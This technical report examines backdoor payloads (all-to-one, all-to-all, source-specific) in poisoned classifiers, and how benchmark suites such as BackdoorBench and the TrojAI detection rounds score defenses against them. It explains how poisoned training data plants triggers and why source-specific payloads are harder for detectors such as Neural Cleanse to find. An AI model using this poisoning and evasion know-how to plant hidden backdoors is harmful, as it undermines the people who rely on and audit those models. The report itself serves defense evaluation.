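# All-to-one and label-specific payloads in backdoor benchmarks and trojan-detection competitions

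## Payloads, triggers and how backdoor defenses are scored

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model handles ordinary inputs about as well as one trained without a backdoor, but when an input carries a pattern chosen by the attacker, it gives the answer the attacker wants. The standard test case is the image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. A backdoor in a classifier has two parts. The trigger is the pattern or change in the input that activates the backdoor, such as a sticker on a road sign. The payload is what the model does once triggered, which for a classifier is the rule that determines the wrong label. In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) borrow both terms from work on malware and hardware trojans and remark that researchers have studied the payload much less than the trigger.

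An all-to-one payload sends every triggered input to the same class, while a label-specific payload makes the wrong answer depend on the input's true class. A defense can do well against the first and badly against the second, and readers may not be able to tell from a single overall score which payload the evaluators tested.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a model. The user accepts the model if it is accurate enough on held-out images, so a dishonest trainer has to insert a backdoor while keeping that accuracy high enough to pass.

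The attacker picks a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger onto copies of them, labels the copies as the payload requires, and adds them to the training set. Training then proceeds mostly as usual, although Gu and colleagues sometimes had to adjust settings such as the step size. The attack changes only the network's weights, not its design. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and 10% was enough in these experiments.

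The first tests used MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. Gu and colleagues tried two payloads. In their "single-target attack", they labeled triggered images of one digit i as another digit j, and trained a model for each of the 90 possible pairs. In the all-to-all attack, they labeled triggered images of every digit i as i+1.

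Both the single-target and all-to-all attacks worked almost perfectly. Gu and colleagues measured error against the poisoned labels, so a low error means a successful attack. The worst of the 90 single-target models had an error of 0.09% on triggered images, which the journal version of *BadNets* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) restates as a success rate of 99.91%. The all-to-all model averaged 0.56%, ranging from 0.18% for the digit 1 to 0.99% for the digit 9. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network without a backdoor, so a user who tested it on clean images would have found nothing wrong.

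A second set of tests used photographs of US traffic signs in three broad classes. With a trigger the size of a Post-it note, the models classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also trained models to give marked signs a random wrong label, and accuracy on those signs fell to 1.3% with the yellow-square trigger. This random-label attack has no fixed target and falls outside the payload types defined below.

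### The payload as a function

Suppose a classifier has K classes, numbered 0 to K−1. Let y be the true class of an input x, let T(x) be the same input with the trigger added, and let f be the backdoored model. If the attack works as intended, f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = G(y). The function G, called the payload, maps the true class, or source class, to the target class, which is the class the backdoor makes the model output. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation, and Doan and colleagues use a different letter for the same idea.

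- All-to-one: G(y) = t for every y. There is one target class t, whatever the input shows.
- All-to-all: each source class has its own target. The usual choice is G(y) = (y+1) mod K, which moves every class to the next one and the last class back to the first.
- Source-specific: G(y) = t if y belongs to a chosen set of source classes, and G(y) = y otherwise. The trigger does nothing to inputs from the remaining classes.
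- All-to-X: the attacker divides the source classes into X groups and gives each group its own target. X = 1 is all-to-one, and X = K is all-to-all.

In this report, "label-specific" describes any payload for which the true class affects whether the model outputs a wrong answer or which wrong answer it outputs. Some authors use the term only for source-specific attacks.

The payloads can be compared using a traffic-sign model with four classes: stop (0), speed limit (1), yield (2) and no entry (3). The trigger is always a yellow sticker. The source-specific payload has stop as its only source class, and the all-to-X payload has two groups, {stop, yield} and {speed limit, no entry}.

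| Sign with sticker | All-to-one, t = speed limit | All-to-all | Source-specific, stop → speed limit | All-to-X, X = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit |
| speed limit | speed limit | yield | speed limit | stop |
| yield | speed limit | no entry | yield | speed limit |
| no entry | speed limit | stop | no entry | stop |

The first row is identical across the table, so someone who tested only stop signs with stickers would see the same failure from all four models and could not tell which payload was present. Telling the payloads apart requires triggered inputs from several true classes.

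The columns also differ in what the network has to compute. An all-to-one payload requires it only to detect the sticker, while the others also require it to identify the sign, which makes them harder to learn when poisoned examples are scarce. Wang, Tian and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the training data in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The all-to-one backdoor then worked on 87.8% of triggered images, compared with 50.7% for a payload with five targets and 43.8% for all-to-all. They think such figures explain why designers of defenses have tended to overlook payloads with several targets. The gap is mostly due to the small amount of poisoned data, though, since the all-to-all model in *BadNets* was nearly perfect with far more of it and an easier dataset.

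Papers use the same names for different attacks. In *BadNets*, "single target" means one source digit and one target digit, which is source-specific in this report's terms. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the phrase for a model that returns one label for any triggered input, which is all-to-one. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) makes all-to-one part of its definition of a backdoor and later introduces source-specific attacks as "partial" backdoors. It also describes the *BadNets* method as choosing one target label, stamping the trigger on a random subset of the training images and relabeling them all. That is a reasonable all-to-one attack, but it is not one of the two attacks that Gu and colleagues ran on MNIST. When "BadNets" appears in a list of attacks, it therefore identifies a patch trigger and a way of poisoning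 data, but does not specify G.

The backdoor in the original traffic-sign experiments may not have been source-specific. Gu and colleagues report how their models handled marked stop signs only, so it is unknown whether a marked warning sign kept its correct label. A payload is source-specific only if marked inputs from the classes the attacker meant to leave alone keep their correct labels, so an evaluator has to measure those classes too.

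### Several triggers, several targets

A model can have multiple target classes without having a label-specific payload. Suppose the attacker trains the traffic-sign model to classify any sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit and any sign with a blue sticker as a yield sign. The model then has two all-to-one backdoors, because the wrong answer depends on the color of the sticker and not on the sign beneath it.

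Wang, Tian and colleagues make this distinction between their own attacks, which use a single trigger, and an older design called One-to-N, in which each target class has its own trigger. They tested both against the same defense on CIFAR-10. One-to-N succeeded on fewer than 40% of triggered images at every number of targets they tried. The single-trigger attack also succeeded on fewer than 40% with two targets, but averaged 72.5% with ten. Results for the intermediate numbers of targets varied widely between runs, so the comparison is clearest at two and ten targets.

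Experiments in *Neural Cleanse* suggest the reason. Wang, Yao and colleagues put many backdoors, each with its own trigger and target, into a classifier for 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Once more than eight classes were targets, their statistical test for outlier classes worked poorly. Their search still recovered the correct trigger for every target class, because each target had a single small change that worked on images from any class. An all-to-all backdoor has no such change for any target.

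*Marksman Backdoor* extends the multi-trigger idea to every class. Doan and colleagues train a second network that generates a faint trigger tailored to any given image and target class, so the attacker can choose the target at the moment of use. The attack aims for f(T(c, x)) = c for any class c. This gives the attacker more control than an all-to-all attack, in which a stop sign with a sticker has only one possible wrong label. But Marksman's output depends on the attacker's choice and not on the true class, so testing a defense against it does not show whether the defense works against a label-specific payload.

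### Benchmark suites

Researchers evaluate defenses in two main ways, and payloads enter the two differently.

In a benchmark suite, the evaluators make the attacked models themselves. They poison a dataset, train a model on it, apply a defense and measure the result, usually for many combinations of attack, defense and dataset. They report clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. ASR is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the label the attacker intended, i.e. those for which f(T(x)) = G(y). A good defense lowers ASR and leaves clean accuracy roughly unchanged. Both metrics are necessary because a defense could bring ASR close to zero by making the model inaccurate on all inputs.

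Wang, Yao and colleagues report typical figures for a successful attack before any defense is applied. Their all-to-one backdoor on MNIST had an ASR of 99.90% and a clean accuracy of 98.54%, against 98.88% for a clean model. Wang, Tian and colleagues give a typical all-to-one result for defenses. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with a small white square as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%, then applied six defenses, most of them from the open-source toolkit BackdoorBox. Each defense reduced ASR from 97.4% to below 12.1%. Two of the six only detect triggered inputs and cannot repair a model, so the researchers used them to flag 1% of the training examples and then made the network unlearn those examples. Scores for such methods therefore depend partly on the repair step that the evaluators add.

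ASR can only be interpreted relative to G. For example, an evaluator might score the all-to-all model in the table with code written for all-to-one, which counts how many stickered signs are classified as "speed limit". If the backdoor works perfectly, the test set has equal numbers of each sign, and the evaluator leaves out real speed-limit signs, then only the stop signs count as successes and the reported ASR is 33%. ASR also depends on which triggered inputs the evaluator includes in the denominator. Even with the right G, a low ASR after a defense means only that few triggered inputs still get the label the attacker wanted, and the others may still be misclassified.

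### Detection competitions

In a detection competition, the organizers train the models, some clean and some backdoored, and entrants receive the finished models and must identify which are backdoored. The longest-running example in this report is *TrojAI*, a program run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) among its testing partners. TrojAI runs in rounds with a public leaderboard and focuses on an end user who receives a complete AI system and wants to know whether it is safe to deploy.

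This is model-level detection. Xu and colleagues distinguish it from input-level detection, which checks whether a particular image carries a trigger, and dataset-level detection, which checks whether someone has poisoned the training data. A method that is good at one of these tasks can be useless for another.

An entrant typically estimates the probability that each model contains a backdoor. Organizers usually score these estimates by AUROC or cross-entropy. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector gets 100% and guessing gets 50%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC even if all its probabilities are too high. Cross-entropy penalizes that error because it is the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the right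 answer, averaged over all models. With natural logarithms, answering 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69 per model, while calling a clean model 99% likely to be backdoored gives a loss of 4.6 for that model.

G appears in neither formula. A suite's evaluators need the payload to compute ASR, so their code or settings must specify it. A competition's organizers need to record only whether each model is backdoored. Entrants can therefore receive an accurate score without knowing how many of the backdoors were all-to-one, and leaderboard readers must look for that number in the organizers' documentation or the data released with each model.

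Trigger inversion is one of two families of detector that come up repeatedly in both benchmarks and competitions. For a given class, it uses optimization to search for a small change to the input that makes the model assign clean images from the other classes to that class. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, repeats the search for every class and flags the model if one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, as the target of an all-to-one backdoor would.

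A meta-classifier is a detector that takes a whole model as its input. Its developers train many clean and backdoored models, record how each responds to a set of test inputs, and fit a classifier to the responses. Xu and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 97% with ten test inputs, and *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri et al., 2020) demonstrated a similar approach on thousands of networks.

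## Finding the label mapping in a benchmark suite

A benchmark suite's code or settings must specify the payload, so a reader can find out which label mappings the suite contains. "Contains" can mean several things. A suite *offers* a payload if a user can train a model with it by choosing an option in the code. The developers have *run* a payload if their published experiments include models trained with it. The leaderboard *ranks* defenses on a payload if those models contribute to the displayed scores.

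A benchmark suite's code can offer a payload that its developers never run. Interpreting a published score requires knowing which payloads the developers ran and ranked, while someone planning a new experiment cares more about which ones the code offers. The code and documentation show which payloads a suite offers, the experimental settings in a paper or its supplement show which ones the developers ran, and the leaderboard entries (or the models behind them) show which ones the suite ranks.

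### BackdoorBench in 2022

BackdoorBench is an open-source suite for image classifiers, which Wu, Chen and colleagues introduced in *BackdoorBench* (2022) with eight attacks and nine defenses. They ran each attack against every defense and also with no defense, which makes 8 × (9 + 1) = 80 combinations. They repeated these for five poisoning rates between 0.1% and 10%, four datasets and five network architectures, giving up to 80 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 8,000 "pairs of evaluations", of which at most 7,200 include a defense.

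The main paper's table of the eight attacks does not give their payloads. Wu and colleagues classify each attack by whether the attacker controls only the data or the whole training process. They also classify its trigger by whether people can see it, whether it covers the whole image, how it combines with the image, and whether it is the same on every image. The only hint about the label mapping is the singular "the target class" in the definition of ASR.

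*Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* gives the payload in a list of hyperparameters. The general settings for all attacks, at the top of the list, include the attack target, "all-to-one with class 0". None of the entries for individual attacks changes this, and Wu and colleagues write that the listed settings reproduce the 8,000 results. Every backdoor in the 2022 results therefore sends triggered images to class 0. Each combination of attack and defense has up to 100 results, which vary in poisoning rate, dataset and architecture but not in payload or target class.

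The all-to-one setting may also have affected how well the defenses are tuned. If a defense's inventors recommended values for its settings, Wu and colleagues used them. Otherwise they searched for values that gave results close to the published ones, then kept those values in every other experiment. If they used the suite's general settings during the search, they tuned these defenses on all-to-one backdoors. In that case, a user who switches the payload to all-to-all and changes nothing else may be testing these defenses with unsuitable settings.

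Random variation also makes payloads hard to compare. All the reported results use a single random seed. When Wu and colleagues repeated some of the runs with five seeds, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in some runs, and ASR fell sharply, but it missed the backdoor in others, and ASR stayed high. A single Neural Cleanse failure on an all-to-all model would therefore be weak evidence that the payload caused the failure.

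### What BackdoorBench's code offers

BackdoorBench's current code offers more than its developers ran in 2022. BackdoorBench's tutorial *Build Your Own Backdoor Attack* explains that a data-poisoning attack uses one function to add the trigger and another to change the label. The developers supply all-to-one and all-to-all versions of the label function, and users can add their own. To give an existing trigger a source-specific payload, a user would have to write a new label function.

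According to BackdoorBench's *attack.BadNet* reference page, the option `attack_label_trans` selects the type of label change, and `attack_target` sets the target class for an all-to-one attack. The page gives no default for either, so a reader has to trace where the values come from.

The BackdoorBench README has an example command for training a BadNets model. The command specifies a configuration file, a trigger image and an output folder, but no label option. Any option missing from the command comes from the configuration file, so the payload depends on that file. The output folder is called `badnet_0_1`, which identifies the attack and apparently a poisoning rate of 0.1, but not the payload. The defense script uses the same folder name to find the backdoored model, so anyone who trains models with several payloads should include the payload in the name to avoid testing a defense on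 the wrong model.

Some attacks have a label option that probably doesn't work for them. BackdoorBench lists the same two options for the label-consistent attack, but choosing all-to-all is unlikely to produce an all-to-all backdoor. In this attack, the attacker poisons images that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels, so the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. If the attacker put one trigger on correctly labeled images from every class, the trigger would carry no information about the label, and nothing in the training data would teach the network to classify triggered images from each class as the next class.

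Switching on all-to-all and rerunning the 2022 experiments at the same poisoning rates would also be a mistake. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, so a rate of 0.1% means 50 poisoned images. In an all-to-one attack, all 50 are examples of a single rule, but in an all-to-all attack they leave at least half of the classes with no poisoned example.

| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Poisoned images at 0.1% | Average per source class, all-to-all |
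|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 39,209 | 43 | 39 | 0.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |

A low ASR in the last three rows would probably mean the attack had failed before any defense was applied. At a 10% poisoning rate, by contrast, the all-to-all attacker has about 50 poisoned images per class even on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

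### The extended version

BackdoorBench has since grown to 20 attacks, 32 defenses and 11,492 pairs of evaluations, according to the journal version by Wu, Chen and colleagues (*International Journal of Computer Vision*, August 2025). The added attacks include TaCT, which is source-specific, and Marksman, which lets the attacker choose the target class each time.

The expanded table of attacks in the July 2024 preprint of the extended *BackdoorBench* paper (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) still has no column for the label mapping. Its entries for TaCT and BadNets are identical. In both, the attacker poisons only the data and uses a small, visible patch that is the same on every image. A reader could not tell from the table that TaCT is source-specific. Wu, Chen and colleagues describe their 20 attacks as "diverse enough to cover different types of backdoor attacks", but the table shows this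 diversity only in the triggers and in what the attacker controls.

The "target type" column shows whether the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned training images ("label inconsistent") or leaves them as they are ("label consistent"). It does not identify the payload, since both all-to-one and all-to-all attacks can be label inconsistent. Wu and colleagues also do not apply the distinction uniformly. They mark Marksman as label consistent in the table but cite it as label inconsistent in their review of earlier work.

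The published results probably do not include TaCT or Marksman. Wu and colleagues tested 12 of the 20 attacks against 16 of the 32 defenses. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already reported 12 attacks, 16 defenses and 11,492 pairs in their January 2024 preprint, when the suite had only 16 attacks and included neither TaCT nor Marksman. The developers could have replaced some of the 12 attacks and ended up with the same total, but they more likely added TaCT and Marksman to the code after finishing the experiments.

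Wu and colleagues could also have run an older attack with the all-to-all option, but their own analysis suggests they did not. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the Blended attack, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image, poisoned images pushed the network's weights in more similar directions than clean images did. They attribute this to poisoned images all being "guided to the same target class", while clean images belong to different classes. This would not be true of an all-to-all attack. They also still define ASR by a single target class.

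The evidence for all-to-one is therefore explicit for the 2022 results and indirect, though fairly strong, for the extended ones. The label mapping affects how to read the conclusions about individual attacks. For example, Wu and colleagues conclude that most defenses can easily eliminate BadNets, but BackdoorBench's published results don't show that these defenses would also eliminate the all-to-all attack in the original BadNets experiments.

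### How the leaderboard would treat another payload

Wu and colleagues say the leaderboard presents all the attack and defense pairs they evaluated. It therefore cannot rank defenses on all-to-all or source-specific backdoors if the developers never ran any. The BackdoorBench README describes the leaderboard more broadly, as a comparison of all attacks with all defenses, but the paper covers only 12 attacks and 16 defenses. A reader can tell whether a particular attack counts toward a ranking by looking for its results rather than relying on the list of methods.

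The published grid also has gaps. Twelve attacks, 16 defenses, five poisoning rates, four datasets and four architectures would give 15,360 combinations, not counting undefended runs. That is about a third more than the 11,492 reported. Some defenses depend on a particular kind of network layer, which might account for part of the difference. Two defenses' average scores are comparable only if both were tested against the same attacks in the same settings.

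Adding a second payload to the leaderboard would create a further problem, because one of its main metrics depends on how strong the attack was to begin with. Wu and colleagues summarize results using the defense effectiveness rate (DER), which rewards a fall in ASR and penalizes a fall in clean accuracy:

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defense that changes nothing gets 0.5. A perfect defense, which removes the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy, gets (initial ASR + 1) / 2. In the CIFAR-10 experiments at a poisoning rate of 0.2% described earlier, the all-to-one attack had an ASR of 87.8% and the all-to-all attack 43.8%, so a perfect defense would score 0.94 and 0.72 respectively. It would remove both backdoors completely, but a reader comparing the two scores might conclude that it worked less well against all-to-all backdoors. Reporting the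 ASR before and after the defense for each payload avoids this confusion.

### Reading the payload from the files

When the documentation is unclear about the payload, a reader can often work it out from the data or the models. BackdoorBench has a model zoo where users can download models by dataset, architecture, attack, defense and poisoning rate. They cannot select the payload, but the download includes the poisoned training and test images along with the model.

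The simplest check is to compare each poisoned test image's assigned label with its true class. If every assigned label is the same, the payload is all-to-one. If images from each class are labeled as the next class, the payload is all-to-all. Test labels are better for this than training labels because a label-consistent attacker leaves the training labels unchanged.

This check shows what the attacker intended. To see what the model learned, an evaluator can add the trigger to test images from every class and make a confusion matrix, which counts how often the model predicts each class for each true class. With true classes as rows and predicted classes as columns, a successful all-to-one backdoor fills a single column. An all-to-all backdoor fills the cells one step to the right of the diagonal, and the last class wraps around to the first column. A source-specific backdoor moves only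 the source classes' rows to the target column and leaves the others on the diagonal. The BackdoorBench README lists a script for making confusion matrices.

The number of triggered test images can also help identify the label mapping. The BackdoorBench tutorial tells users to leave the target class out of the triggered test set, since those images would count as successes even if the backdoor did nothing. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, with 1,000 in each of ten classes, so an all-to-one test set should have 9,000 images. An all-to-all test set should have all 10,000, because every class has a new label. A source-specific test set with only one source class should have 1,000.

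BackdoorBench also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. This metric can help reveal when an evaluator has scored an all-to-all backdoor as all-to-one. If the evaluator does this with a perfect backdoor on CIFAR-10 and excludes images from the supposed target class, the reported ASR is only 11%, but robust accuracy is zero because the model misclassifies every triggered image. When both metrics are low before any defense is applied, the evaluator may have used the wrong label mapping.

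### Other toolkits

In most attack code, the label mapping is in the line that assigns the poisoned label. BackdoorMBTI (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at KDD 2025) is a benchmark suite covering several types of data. Its tutorial *Adding New Attacks* includes a function that takes an image `x` and its true label `y`, adds the trigger to `x`, and sets the new label with `y_poison = self.args.attack_target`. The right-hand side does not contain `y`, so the new label is the same for every class and the payload is all-to-one. An all-to-all version would need an expression such as `(y + 1) % K`, where `K` is the number of classes.

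The same function returns the original label with the poisoned one, which makes the mapping easy to tabulate. The example training command in BackdoorMBTI's *Getting Started* specifies the data type, dataset, attack, model and poisoning rate, but has no option for the label mapping. This is good evidence about the sample attack but weaker evidence about the whole suite, since other attacks could assign labels differently.

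The data type of a setting can also indicate the label mapping. In SecML-Torch, a general library for testing machine-learning security, the backdoor dataset class has a setting called `trigger_label`, a single integer that defaults to 0 (*Source code for secmlt.adv.poisoning.backdoor*). One integer can specify a target class but not a mapping from many classes to many targets, so the default is all-to-one with class 0 as the target, as in BackdoorBench's 2022 experiments.

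TrojanZoo is an older suite that Wu and colleagues consider the closest to their own. They list the factors its developers analyzed, including the size and transparency of the trigger, the complexity of the data, and the balance between detecting a backdoor and recovering from it. The list does not mention the label mapping, but a summary by the developers of a competing suite is poor evidence of what TrojanZoo offers. TrojanZoo's attack settings would be much better evidence. The relevant settings are a source class, a list of target classes, or a label function that uses the true class.

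BackdoorBox requires the same check. The researchers who tested all-to-X attacks took most of their defenses from it, which shows that those defenses can run on models with label-specific payloads, but not that BackdoorBox has an option for creating such models. According to a copy of the toolkit's README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, users can extract the poisoned dataset and the attacked model, so they can at least compare labels directly.

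The attacks to look for in the backdoor-toolbox repository are TaCT and an all-to-all version of BadNets. Finding either would show only that the repository offers it. To learn whether a paper that uses the repository included that attack, a reader would still need the paper's list of experiments, and an entry that lists only "BadNets" would not show which version was used.

### Text classifiers with two classes

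OpenBackdoor is a toolkit for text classifiers, with 11 attacks and four defenses. The example configuration in its *Config* uses SST-2, a collection of sentences with either negative or positive sentiment. With just two classes, some distinctions between payloads disappear.

Let negative be class 0 and positive be class 1, and suppose the attacker wants triggered negative sentences to be classified as positive. If the payload is all-to-one with positive as the target, then G(0) = 1 and G(1) = 1. If it is source-specific with negative as the only source class, then G(0) = 1, and G(1) = 1 because positive sentences keep their correct label. The two payloads are the same function, so an attack on the only non-target class is both all-to-one and source-specific.

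A source-specific backdoor has to change the answer for some non-target classes and leave at least one other unchanged, so it needs at least three classes. SST-2 has only two, so a backdoor with a single target class is all-to-one there, even if researchers call it source-specific. A defense's success against that attack shows how it handles an all-to-one backdoor, and counting that success as evidence about source-specific backdoors in general would be misleading.

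All-to-all still differs from all-to-one because it swaps the classes, with G(0) = 1 and G(1) = 0. But if positive is treated as the target, the usual triggered test set leaves out positive sentences, so a perfect all-to-one backdoor and a perfect all-to-all backdoor both have an ASR of 100%. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to add the trigger to positive sentences as well, which an all-to-one model will still classify as positive and an all-to-all model will classify as negative.

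OpenBackdoor includes several datasets for each task, so a reader should check how many classes a dataset has before interpreting the payload.

### Payload coverage by suite

In the table below, "unchecked" means that the reader still needs to consult the suite's code or experimental settings. The suite may well offer the payload and document it clearly.

| Suite | Default payload | Payloads offered | Payloads in published results | Source of each entry |
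|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench, 2022 | All-to-one, class 0, in the published experiments | Unchecked for the 2022 code | All-to-one only | Default and results: supplement by Wu and colleagues |
| BackdoorBench, extended | Unchecked; the configuration file sets it | All-to-one and all-to-all label functions; source-specific through TaCT; attacker-chosen targets through Marksman | Probably all-to-one only | Default: BackdoorBench README. Offered: BackdoorBench tutorial and 2024 attack table by Wu and colleagues. Results: inferred from the January and July 2024 preprints |
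| BackdoorMBTI | All-to-one in the sample attack | All-to-one; others unchecked | Unchecked | Default and offered: BackdoorMBTI tutorial |
| OpenBackdoor | Unchecked; the example configuration uses a two-class dataset | Unchecked | Unchecked | Dataset: OpenBackdoor configuration page |
| TrojanZoo | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | None yet; look for source-class and target-class settings |
| BackdoorBox | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | None yet; compare labels in the poisoned dataset |
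| backdoor-toolbox | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | None yet; look for all-to-all BadNets and TaCT |

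## Source classes and conditions in the NIST TrojAI rounds

Information about a detection competition's payloads comes from the organizers' records, which are fairly detailed for TrojAI because NIST designed the rounds as experiments. In each round, NIST varied a few properties of the models, called factors, across a small number of levels to test which ones made backdoors harder to detect. In Rounds 2 and 3, one factor was the number of source classes.

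In the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The five detection rounds on image classification account for 6,479 of these. In most rounds NIST released a training set of models with the answers and kept two more sets hidden, a test set and a holdout set. NIST ran entrants' uploaded software on the test set and posted the scores. It used the holdout set to check whether entrants had tuned their software to the test set over many submissions. Entrants never saw the test models during the competition, so they could not work out a payload by adding stickers to images and checking how the models classified them.

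### Round 1

Round 1 had 1,000 training models, each of which sorted invented traffic signs into five classes. The trigger was a polygon of a single color on the face of the sign. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the data page for the round, lists three factors:

- the network architecture (three kinds);
- the size of the polygon, which covered about 6% or about 20% of the sign;
- the share of images in the target class that were poisoned, about 10% or about 50%.

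The last of these is a share of the target class, while the poisoning rate used elsewhere in this report is a share of the whole training set. If five classes have equal numbers of clean images and the attacker adds poisoned images until they make up half of the target class, they make up only a sixth of the training set.

NIST inspected scatter plots of detectors' cross-entropy against each factor, saw no clear pattern, and concluded that none of the three predicted how difficult detection would be. The result has no bearing on payloads, because the number of source classes was not one of the factors.

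The data page does not give the number of source classes for each trigger. It refers to "the target class" in the singular, which suggests one target per model, but the payload could still be either all-to-one or source-specific. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020), a talk by NIST staff, describes an attacker who adds stop signs with yellow squares to the training data and labels them as speed-limit signs. This resembles a source-specific attack, but the talk uses it as a general example of trojans and does not state that Round 1 used it.

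To confirm the payload, a reader can start with `METADATA.csv`, which NIST includes with every dataset. Making a confusion matrix would take more work than in later rounds, because the Round 1 model folders contain only clean example images and the user would have to recreate the polygon. The user would also need to exclude four training models that NIST mislabeled as poisoned. A software bug left these models, and two test models, without a trigger.

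Entrants did well on Round 1, whatever payload it contained. NIST set a cross-entropy target of 0.3465, half the loss from always answering 50%. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020) gives holdout results for the four teams that had met the target on the test set. IceTorch had the best submission, with a cross-entropy of 0.225 and an AUROC of 97.1%. Perspecta also met the target, with 0.281 and 92.0%. The other two teams missed it on the holdout, with losses of 0.399 and 0.414, although both had AUROCs of about 89%.

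### One, two or all source classes

Round 2 is the most useful TrojAI round for studying payloads. It had 1,104 training models and 144 test models, and each model classified 5 to 25 kinds of sign. According to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, the models varied in the number of classes (about 10 or about 20), the type of trigger, and the number of classes attacked (one, two or all). The trigger was either a polygon on the sign or a photographic filter over the whole image, such as a sepia tone. NIST called the filters "Instagram" triggers.

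Each backdoored model had one trigger and one target class. A model was therefore all-to-one if the trigger affected all classes, and source-specific if it affected one or two. NIST mixed both types in a single test, so entrants had to detect both payloads without knowing which type they were dealing with.

The source-specific models are likely to be harder for *Neural Cleanse* and similar detectors, which look for one small change that works on images from all the other classes. With a single source class, the planted trigger works on only a fraction of those images, and the fraction shrinks as the number of classes grows:

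| Classes in the model | Non-target classes affected: one source | Two sources | All | Possible source–target pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 50% | 100% | 20 |
| 15 | 7% | 14% | 100% | 210 |
| 25 | 4% | 8% | 100% | 600 |

A detector can instead search each source–target pair separately, but with 25 classes this takes 600 searches rather than 25. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) notes that the defenses it reviews concentrate on backdoors that work on any source class, and that the property that makes those backdoors easy to plant also exposes them to detection.

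Searching by pair also raises the risk of false positives. Some signs look alike, so a small change may make even a clean model classify one as another. A detector that checks 600 pairs has more chances to find such a change and mistake it for a trigger. Reese and colleagues write that false positives were a major problem throughout the program and that many of them came from ordinary misclassification.

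A source-specific backdoor also takes care to plant. If the trigger appears only on stop signs during training, the network may learn to classify any sign with the trigger as a speed limit, as may have happened in *BadNets*. The TrojAI team often addressed this by also putting the trigger on training examples from other classes and keeping their correct labels, so that the network had to learn the combination of trigger and source class. Reese and colleagues do not say how consistently the team did this in each round.

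The number of source classes also affects how many poisoned examples come from each one. Suppose a model has 25 classes with 1,000 clean images each, and 250 poisoned images are added to the target class so that they make up 20% of it. With one source class, all 250 come from that class, but if every other class is a source, each contributes only about ten. A difference in detection between models with different numbers of source classes could therefore come partly from the amount of poisoned data per class.

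NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* describes Round 3 as having the same design as Round 2 plus adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small, deliberately misleading changes so that it learns to resist them. NIST used two methods and three strengths, and altered either 10% or 30% of the training batches. The round had 1,008 training models and 288 test models. Reese and colleagues explain that robust models make it easier to tell planted triggers from changes that would fool any network. This should help most with source-specific backdoors, where clean models are more likely to contain a pair of classes that could be mistaken for a backdoor.

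### Why a pooled score hides the difference

NIST wrote that it wanted to learn how the Round 2 factors affected detection, but its pages for Rounds 2 and 3 do not report detection scores by number of attacked classes. The final report's round-by-round analysis of image classifiers begins with Round 4. Readers can still work out some limits on a team's performance from its overall AUROC alone.

When every group of backdoored models is compared with the same clean models, the overall AUROC is the average of the groups' AUROCs, weighted by the number of backdoored models in each. Suppose NIST used one, two and all source classes equally often. A detector that was perfect on all-to-one models and guessed on the others would have an AUROC of (100 + 50 + 50) / 3, or about 67%. A detector with an overall AUROC of 90% must average at least 85% on the source-specific models, because it cannot exceed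 100% on the all-to-one models. A high enough overall score in Round 2 is therefore evidence of source-specific detection, though the detector could still be weak on models with only one source class.

Anyone who can run a detector can break down its results by number of source classes, because NIST has since released the test and holdout sets for both rounds, and `METADATA.csv` records the factors. This requires scoring the detector separately on models with one, two and all source classes, using the same clean models each time. However, an equal split would leave only 24 backdoored models per level in the Round 2 test set.

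Round 3 also makes it easy to check the payload. Its folders contain triggered images from every class and the model's outputs for them, so a user can make the confusion matrix described in the previous section without creating new images.

### Conditions on the trigger in Round 4

In December 2020, *Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2020) announced that a model could now contain several triggers at once and that a trigger could be made to work only under certain conditions. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* record for the round lists 1,008 training models, one more than the final report does, and describes them all as adversarially trained.

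Reese and colleagues define three conditions for image triggers:

- *Class*: the trigger works only on images of a particular source class. Anywhere else, the model gives the correct answer.
- *Spatial*: the trigger works only in a particular place, such as the bottom left of the sign.
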